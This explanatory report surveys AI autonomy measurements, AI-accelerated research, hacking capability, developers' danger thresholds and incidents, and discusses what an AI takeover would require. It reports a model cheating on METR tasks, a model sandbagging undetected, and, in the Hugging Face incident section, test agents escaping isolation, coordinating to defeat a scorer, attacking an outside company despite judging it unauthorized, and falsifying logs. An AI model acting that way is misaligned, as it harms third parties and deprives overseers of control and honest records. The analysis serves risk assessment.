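METR measures autonomy with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes at a given success rate. It introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and sets out the method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Then it runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

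**Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)**

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which its chance of success is one half), and *b* sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. The agent's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on METR's original tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour horizon resembles what a new hire could do in two hours, and an experienced employee would get more done.

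In March 2025, METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used more long tasks and found that it had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days since 2024. After METR corrected a statistical mistake, the figure since 2023 became 129 days (95% range: 104 to 158), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR data accessed in October 2026.

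| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5 to 55.1 hours |

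The first three rows predate the correction, which made only a small difference to Opus 4.5.

The ranges get very wide towards the bottom of the table. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes David Rein of METR on the Opus 4.6 result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and estimated the times for the rest.

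Cheating makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

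Some doublings are harder than others, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model that learns to do the short ones can soon do the long ones too, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the growth before 2025 was therefore easy. But the horizon then grew twelvefold in just under a year, from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.6, which is a doubling about every three months. All of that growth was beyond the easy two-to-30-minute range.

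*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, adds much longer tasks and open-ended ones that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that growth is still exponential on some abilities, but that models do worse on judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Even there, the best models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

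This matters more for takeover than for most uses of AI. An AI trying to seize power would have to decide whom to approach, what to hide and when to act, and no program could immediately check whether it had chosen well.

Real work also seems to be harder for AI than METR's tidy tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's, and Naam says the gap is growing. Part of the gap may come from the choice of tasks, since a company's daily work depends on context that nobody has written down. An attempt at conquest would also involve plenty of work that depends on such context.

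### From 17 hours to a month

A month-long task is about 160 hours of human work. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time until it reaches 160 hours is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed, which is log₂(160 / current horizon). Mythos Preview's horizon of 17.4 hours would need to double 3.2 times, which would take 413 days at one doubling every 129 days, or 627 days at the older rate of one every 196 days. The model's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours would need to double 5.7 times.

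| Month-long tasks at | Doubling every 129 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | May 2027 | December 2027 |
| 80% success | April 2028 | April 2029 |

The choice of doubling time moves the first date by seven months, and uncertainty about the starting point moves it by more. At the faster rate, the 95% range for Mythos Preview gives dates from October 2026 to October 2027. If Naam's factor of 33 held steady, AI would need five more doublings, or about 21 months, before it could do the same with a company's real work.

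### AI's part in AI research

Both doubling times are based on past data, and AI may now be speeding up its own development. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

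If Claude did 26% of the work and took up no staff time, the same staff could get through about 1.35 times as much work. The true effect could be larger, because staff also use Claude on work that it doesn't lead, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time.

Anthropic has also tested Claude's research judgment by comparing its choice of next step with the human's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

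METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating whether AI had sped up the company's overall progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, on an index that combines many benchmarks. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

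This is the best outside evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so nobody else can check how METR weighed it. The figure also drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Either Anthropic has sped up more than its competitors, or something about its scores exaggerates the change.

For AI to double the overall rate of progress, it would have to speed up researchers' discoveries by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because developers use more computing power and because researchers find ways to get more out of it. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total to four units without adding computing power any faster would require three units from researchers, so their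 discoveries would have to come three times as fast. If discoveries used to account for two-thirds of progress, they would have to come two and a half times as fast.

Discoveries, in turn, depend on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the pace of discovery goes up with the square root of labour:

**Pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)**

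If discoveries grow with the square root of labour, tripling them with the same experiments would take nine times the labour. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that AI must now be multiplying labour about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally say twelvefold. The square root is a simplification, and the estimate is sensitive to it. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, tripling discoveries would take only about five times the labour.

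Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. But in late November one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

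The disagreement affects the crossover. Greenblatt's guesses at takeover risk start when AI triples the speed of AI research. If he means the pace of discovery and Cotra is right, Anthropic is already near that point. By Google's October account, Google is nowhere near it. If Anthropic's doubled pace lasts, it would also halve the time between any two thresholds.

### Hacking

Hacking ability makes both misuse and misalignment more dangerous. A criminal can use a model to break into computers, and a misaligned model could use the same ability to escape its developer's systems and spread.

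In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the best models of late 2025 completed about half of the apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete a task requiring more than ten years' experience. It estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could do unaided was doubling about every eight months. That is slower than METR's trend, but the two organisations tested different sets of models on different tasks.

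In April 2026, the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The institute thinks the attack would take a person about 20 hours, and the model finished it in three of ten attempts.

The institute has also tested the simpler skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, such as getting access to a server. Success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though the institute thought models were unlikely to complete the whole process in real conditions.

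The claim that misuse comes first therefore fits cyberattacks less well than it fits biology. As with Ngo's agents, a model needs the same skill to carry out a network attack by itself whether it is following a malicious person's instructions or pursuing its own misaligned goals. No capability test measures which of these attacks would become possible first.

### Why the two trends don't fit on one chart

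Expertise and autonomy have no common scale, so we can't plot them together to find how many years apart they reach dangerous levels. Expertise is measured in percentages of questions and autonomy in hours, and nobody knows how many hours of autonomy equal ten percentage points on a virology test.

Even a single line is hard to interpret. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that judging the speed of AI progress requires a scale with equal steps, like degrees Celsius, and that no measure of AI ability has one. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. In Fithian's result, for example, a tenfold gain in time horizon was a small step in one place and a large one in another.

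Both measures also have upper limits. A perfect score on the virology test would be only 2.3 times o3's, so the test can't measure much further improvement. METR's tasks could only measure up to around 16 hours, so it had to write longer ones. If results level off near the top of either scale, the cause may be the test's limit rather than slower progress.

The biggest obstacle is that nobody agrees on how much autonomy a takeover would need. Human specialists provide a natural comparison for expertise, but there is no equivalent for taking over the world. One unknown is whether the work can be divided. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people, or many copies of an AI, could do them at the same time. If a takeover could be divided that way, existing time horizons might already be long enough, but if it requires one coherent plan in which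 each step depends on the last, even a month-long horizon may be far too short.

Reliability is another unknown. If a plan has ten stages that must all succeed, an AI with a 50% chance at each stage completes the plan about one time in a thousand, and one with an 80% chance completes it about one time in nine. An ordinary agent can try again when it fails, but one that fails at a takeover may alert the people who can shut it down, so it might need a success rate closer to 99% at each stage. Extending METR's curve for Mythos Preview to 99% gives a time horizon of only three or four minutes, although METR says it can't measure such high reliability accurately.

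The gap between the two trends depends heavily on these choices. If dangerous expertise arrived with o3 in April 2025 and a takeover needs a month-long horizon at 50% success, the gap is about two years at the faster doubling time. If a takeover instead needs a year-long horizon of 2,000 hours, the gap is nearly three and a half years, ending in September 2028. If o3's expertise was not enough to make an attacker dangerous, as the laboratory trial suggests, dangerous expertise arrived later and the gap is shorter in both cases.

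## Which danger thresholds developers reached first

Before releasing a powerful model, AI companies decide whether it is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and the largest companies publish some of these decisions. If catastrophic misuse becomes possible before catastrophic misalignment, companies should reach their misuse thresholds first. Anthropic and OpenAI both did so in 2025, and in both cases the danger was biological weapons.

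Each decision covers one model in detail but has no comparison group, and the company that made the decision also built the model, chose the tests and set the threshold.

### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and it requires stronger safeguards for more capable models (Anthropic, 2023). Until May 2025, all of the company's models were released under the AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) safeguards. Anthropic trained these models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and protected their weights against opportunistic thieves.

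Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the next threshold, CBRN-3, as the ability to "significantly assist" people with only a basic scientific or technical education in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons. Because of the "or", a model could cross the threshold by helping with one stage, even if its user was bound to fail at another.

Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold for Anthropic to keep it under ASL-2, but it had improved on tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic therefore decided to launch its next top model with ASL-3 safeguards, whether or not the model turned out to need them. It wanted to practise using the safeguards before they became necessary.

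Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the tests, and some outside experts told Anthropic that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, though it had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it kept the option of going back to ASL-2. Anthropic explained that its policy requires the higher standard unless it has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold.

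The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' messages and Claude's replies as they appear and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Biosecurity experts had advised Anthropic that AI would help an attacker mostly by answering repeated questions over a long project. Anthropic therefore designed the classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, which reliably get past a model's safeguards, rather than to hide single facts that anyone can look up. Slower monitoring systems looked for anything the classifiers had missed, and the company paid outsiders who reported jailbreaks.

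Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and a limit on outgoing data made the large weight files slow to steal. The controls were mainly meant to stop sophisticated criminals and terrorists, not governments.

Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4, the next level up. Since March 2025, its policy had also included a higher weapons threshold, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state, and two thresholds for AI research. A model would reach the lower research threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level research, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

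The research thresholds were the policy's closest equivalent to a misalignment threshold. If a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have to identify the most pressing misalignment risks and explain how it had dealt with them. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that even Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model than Opus 4, had not crossed that threshold. In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues wrote that the policy had so far come into force mainly because of misuse.

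### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a High model until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. In biology, a model is High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or can itself complete the whole process without people.

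OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching High in biology, and it gave ChatGPT Agent that rating in July (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). The rating was also a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice that much. The two companies reached similar conclusions within two months, but these were not fully independent because the companies relied on similar evidence. For instance, SecureBio advised Anthropic and also wrote a virology test that OpenAI uses.

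Google's framework sets an early warning below each of its danger levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the early warning for cyberattacks by June 2025, before Google announced in August that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the one for help with CBRN weapons.

Google also had two levels for what it calls instrumental reasoning, which covers a model's ability to undermine human control without people noticing. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached neither. This is some of the clearest evidence that misuse comes first, because one company tested the same model for both dangers. But it covers only one model in mid-2025, and an early warning for misuse is a lower threshold than a full danger level for misalignment.

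At OpenAI, the hacking threshold came after the biology threshold. GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios. In December, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach its High level in cybersecurity. That level covers models that can break into well-defended systems through unknown flaws, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial sites. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

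Six months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model, Astra. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached that level. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

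This finding is better supported than the ones about biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which experts gave the model a target and supervised it for safety but offered no ideas. Astra compromised a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The security company Irregular also tested Astra and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The extent of Astra's ability is therefore still somewhat uncertain, but much less uncertain than whether a chatbot can get a novice through months of laboratory work.

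### The order of the decisions

The table lists the main decisions by date. It includes findings that a model was below a threshold where they bear on the order.

| Date | Company | Area | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Biology | Could not rule out CBRN-3 for Claude Opus 4, so activated ASL-3 |
| June 2025 | Google | Cyber | Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the early warning |
| June 2025 | Google | Loss of control | Gemini 2.5 Pro was below both levels for instrumental reasoning |
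| July 2025 | OpenAI | Biology | Treated ChatGPT Agent as High |
| August 2025 | Google | CBRN | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the early warning |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | AI research | Judged Claude Opus 4.5 below AI R&D-4, but found this hard to establish |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Cyber | Treated a model as High for the first time |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | AI research | Judged Claude Opus 4.6 below AI R&D-4, with growing difficulty |
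| August 2026 | Anthropic | Loss of control | Raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Cyber | Found that Astra had reached Critical |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | AI research | Found that Astra was below High |

OpenAI's models reached the High threshold in biology seven months before they reached it in hacking, but they reached Critical in hacking first. Astra fell short on all four of OpenAI's tests for Critical ability in biology, more than a year after ChatGPT Agent reached High. The reversal between High and Critical fits the change in Amodei's sequence, which by June 2026 put cyberattack ahead of biology.

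None of these companies had found that a model crossed a threshold for misalignment itself. The closest category was AI research. Astra solved 78% of a set of real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, but OpenAI still rated it below High.

### When precaution counts as a crossing

In May 2025, Anthropic became too uncertain about biological weapons to keep using its old safeguards, but failing to rule out a danger doesn't show that it exists. A model that could enable a novice to make such a weapon might have arrived much later, or might not exist yet. In the laboratory trial that summer, the best models from the same three companies gave novices no clear benefit.

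OpenAI still treats its models as High in biology partly as a precaution. Astra passed three of the company's four tests for this level, but OpenAI thinks two of them may have become too easy to be informative, and it says further laboratory trials could change its conclusion. The threshold on the virology test is 31%, about the level of a strong specialist. The o3 model had beaten that by April 2025, three months before OpenAI treated any model as High. The official date for reaching High therefore depends on how the company weighs several tests against one another, and a stricter reading of one test would have changed it.

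Precaution also affects how far apart the two dangers appear. By November 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic was also finding the AI R&D-4 threshold hard to rule out. It decided that the model was below the threshold, but promised a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It published the first report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and acknowledged that its assessments had become "more subjective than we would like".

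Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed its biology threshold, so it acted as if the model had. It was also unsure about its AI research threshold, but there it decided that the model had not crossed and still did much of what a crossing would have required. If both count as precautionary crossings, biology came first by only six months.

The reassurance about AI research was also weaker than Anthropic made it sound. Its February 2026 Risk Report argued that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research in any field was very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR did not claim that the risk was high, but a company that can't convincingly show it is below a threshold is in a similar position to the one with biology in May 2025.

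### A threshold that covers both dangers

Hacking ability helps both malicious people and misaligned models, so Astra's Critical rating can't show that misuse comes first. OpenAI required safeguards both against people using Astra to attack well-defended systems and against Astra attacking such systems without being asked.

The danger of misalignment came up earlier in Astra's development than the danger of misuse. Outsiders could not misuse the model until OpenAI released it in September, but it was already running on the company's computers in August. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It was already pausing internal work with Astra where security was too weak and monitoring the rest for signs of misalignment.

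A security incident in July involving other OpenAI models had added to the urgency. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped some training for two weeks. It had previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest. Its new system covered every training run and test in which its strongest models used tools, and used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. After an alert about a serious breach, staff were to stop the work if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

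The biology rating in 2025 had not brought anything on this scale, and the safeguards then were mostly against misuse by customers and theft. A chatbot with knowledge of virology is dangerous mainly when the wrong people use it, but a model that can break out of a secure computer is also dangerous where its developer keeps it. As models gain that sort of ability, whether companies face misuse or misalignment first may depend more on where a model is running than on what it can do.

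### Thresholds where tests exist

Developers may have reached biology thresholds first partly because those thresholds are easier to define. A company can set one at the test score of a strong virologist, but there are no human experts in AI takeover whose scores could serve the same purpose.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may have only taught the models to do well on those tests. She adds that companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that outsiders could check.

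OpenAI rates models' capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The third area measures how well a model can do research, and a model might be excellent at research and perfectly obedient. So a badly misaligned model would not cross any of these thresholds unless it was also highly capable in one of the three areas. OpenAI recognised in August 2026 that it needed an approach beyond the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whether or not the model had reached a threshold.

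Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, but it has no separate category for cyberattack. A list of Anthropic's decisions alone would therefore leave out cyberattack, the danger that its chief executive thought had arrived first.

Companies also set their thresholds for misuse and misalignment at different levels. To cross CBRN-3, a model has to help someone with a basic scientific education make or obtain CBRN weapons. To cross Anthropic's current threshold for AI research, AI has to double the pace of progress, which in Cotra's simple model of research means tripling the pace of discovery. By Greenblatt's guesses, takeover already accounts for far more expected deaths than epidemics at that point. A company with a low threshold for misuse and a high one for misalignment will reach the misuse threshold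 first even if the two dangers grow at the same rate.

Autonomy looks less distant if the threshold is lower. In 2024, one of Anthropic's benchmarks for autonomy was software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. METR later put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4.9 hours, so a model was well inside that range by November 2025, again about six months after ASL-3. The biology threshold was still reached first. The autonomy benchmark also doesn't measure whether a model would use its autonomy badly.

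### Changing the rules

Companies revise their thresholds as they learn more, so dates from different years are hard to compare. Anthropic, for example, revised its policy on 14 May 2025, shortly before it activated ASL-3 and about a week before it launched Opus 4. The policy had never required ASL-3 security to prevent theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revision widened this exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

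Ryan Greenblatt complained at the time that Anthropic had quietly weakened its requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. Anthropic called the revision minor. The revision did not change the CBRN-3 threshold, so it does not affect when it became hard to rule out that Opus 4 had reached it. But "ASL-3" now stood for less protection than readers of the earlier policy would have expected, and classifiers would not stop an attacker who had stolen the model.

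A larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. In the 2025 version, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new version relies on published safety goals and regular risk reports. After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added in April that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, but this is much weaker than a promise to pause. The organisers of a critical statement from the Center for AI Safety, published in November, accused the company of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause.

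The rewrite did make the two dangers easier to compare. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to make a case about misalignment only after a model crossed a research threshold. It now rates that risk in each report, whether or not the model has crossed a threshold. The ratings are vague, but they put misuse and misalignment on roughly the same scale.

A blog post about the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights two ratings that got worse, one for misalignment and one for known chemical and biological weapons. The weapons rating worsened after Anthropic discovered a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. Neither rating went above "low". By its own account, then, the company no longer saw a clear difference between the two risks, though its weapons rating took safeguards into account and might have been much higher without them.

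In April 2026 Anthropic also clarified its threshold for AI research. The February wording, about compressing two years of progress into one, could have meant doubling either researchers' productivity or the overall rate of AI progress. Anthropic chose the second, which is a much higher bar because, on Cotra's model, doubling researchers' labour would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Under the first reading, Anthropic would probably have crossed the threshold well before the summer.

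Even the stricter version may have been close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### METR's review of misalignment risk

The best outside check on Anthropic's misalignment rating is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026). The three METR researchers worked only from the company's internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR kept all its conclusions.

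Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If such misalignment did exist, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, so its argument depends mostly on the first two claims.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

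This supports the view that misalignment becomes dangerous at a higher level of capability than misuse. Anthropic had already spent more than a year guarding against its models' use for weapons when the models were probably still too weak to cause a catastrophe on their own. But a risk that is low because models are weak will rise as they get stronger, unless alignment or safeguards improve enough to compensate.

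The models' abilities are also getting harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model made poor choices on an open-ended research task. Some of METR's confidence that the model was not a sudden leap came from evidence Anthropic had shared privately.

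A model might also hide its misalignment, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with biology. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may be better at acting covertly, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety rules, but also harder to monitor. Astra could deliberately underperform without getting caught when testers told it to. The UK AI Security Institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it would succeed.

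Models can also distort biology tests, usually by refusing to answer. OpenAI allows for this by counting every refusal as a correct answer, which gives a cautious upper estimate. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%. Nobody can correct an alignment test this way, because a model hiding its aims gives the same answers as a well-behaved one.

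## What recorded incidents show about the order

Thresholds concern what a model could do, but by late 2026 there were incidents to compare. People had used AI to attack others, and AI agents had attacked companies without anyone telling them to. Nearly all the confirmed harm was to computer systems, so these incidents are better evidence about hacking than about epidemics.

### Attacks that people intended

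In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that spies were using its model Claude to do most of their hacking. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the spies manipulated Claude Code, the company's programming tool, into trying to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the attempts succeeded. Underhill's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible and that AI did up to 90% of the work.

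That percentage doesn't measure how much AI helped the state hackers. They could have attacked the same organisations without it, and nobody knows how much less they would have achieved.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. By then, criminals and lone individuals were working the same way as the spies. People chose the targets and looked through the stolen data, and AI agents did much of the rest.

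Hackers whom public reporting links to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They stole email from at least eight organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. Criminals who probably belong to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records. They also broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

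A cell in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for conventional weapons. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but not all. The cell then test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, since members of the cell asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong.

The report's five biology cases are the closest to the catastrophes forecasters fear, but also the least clear. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." One spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu, but classifiers restricted the work to two of Anthropic's weakest models, which probably gave limited help. Another had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour. The proposed research, on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, was meant to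 find changes that weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. In each task, an agent had to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had relaxed the models' usual safeguards and intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

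OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to training runs in the spring. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in an internal service for installing software, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet through the same service. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who later handled security didn't know about it or didn't see its significance. In early July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the agents' messages, and resumed testing. By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board and reached the internet again.

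METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the fullest outside account, found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share took part, though most of the others may never have come across the board.

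Most of the agents on the board had tasks they couldn't solve. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag without solving the tasks. But they had read the research paper behind the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They split into teams to find a way around this check, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work. METR thinks they mainly hoped to learn how the scorer operated. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check.

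Some agents recognised that they were going too far. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and "could be risky", then continued, "Yet goal solution." Agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

The agents gained administrator-level access to several clusters of Hugging Face's computers, but the known damage was small. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face found an intruder had accessed "several credentials" and "a limited set of internal datasets", but found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models. What the agents were looking for limited the damage more than their access did.

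OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, almost ten weeks after the first note. By then agents had also gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day, and on 21 July it disclosed that its models had carried out the attack. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible.

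METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, had to rely on "often-unreliable AI agents" for much of the reading, and covered only part of the period. OpenAI could redact the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions, though it stands by its findings.

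### Other agents on the open internet

Fortune (2026) reported in August that the same agents had also hacked four other services. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens more incidents. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in others agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

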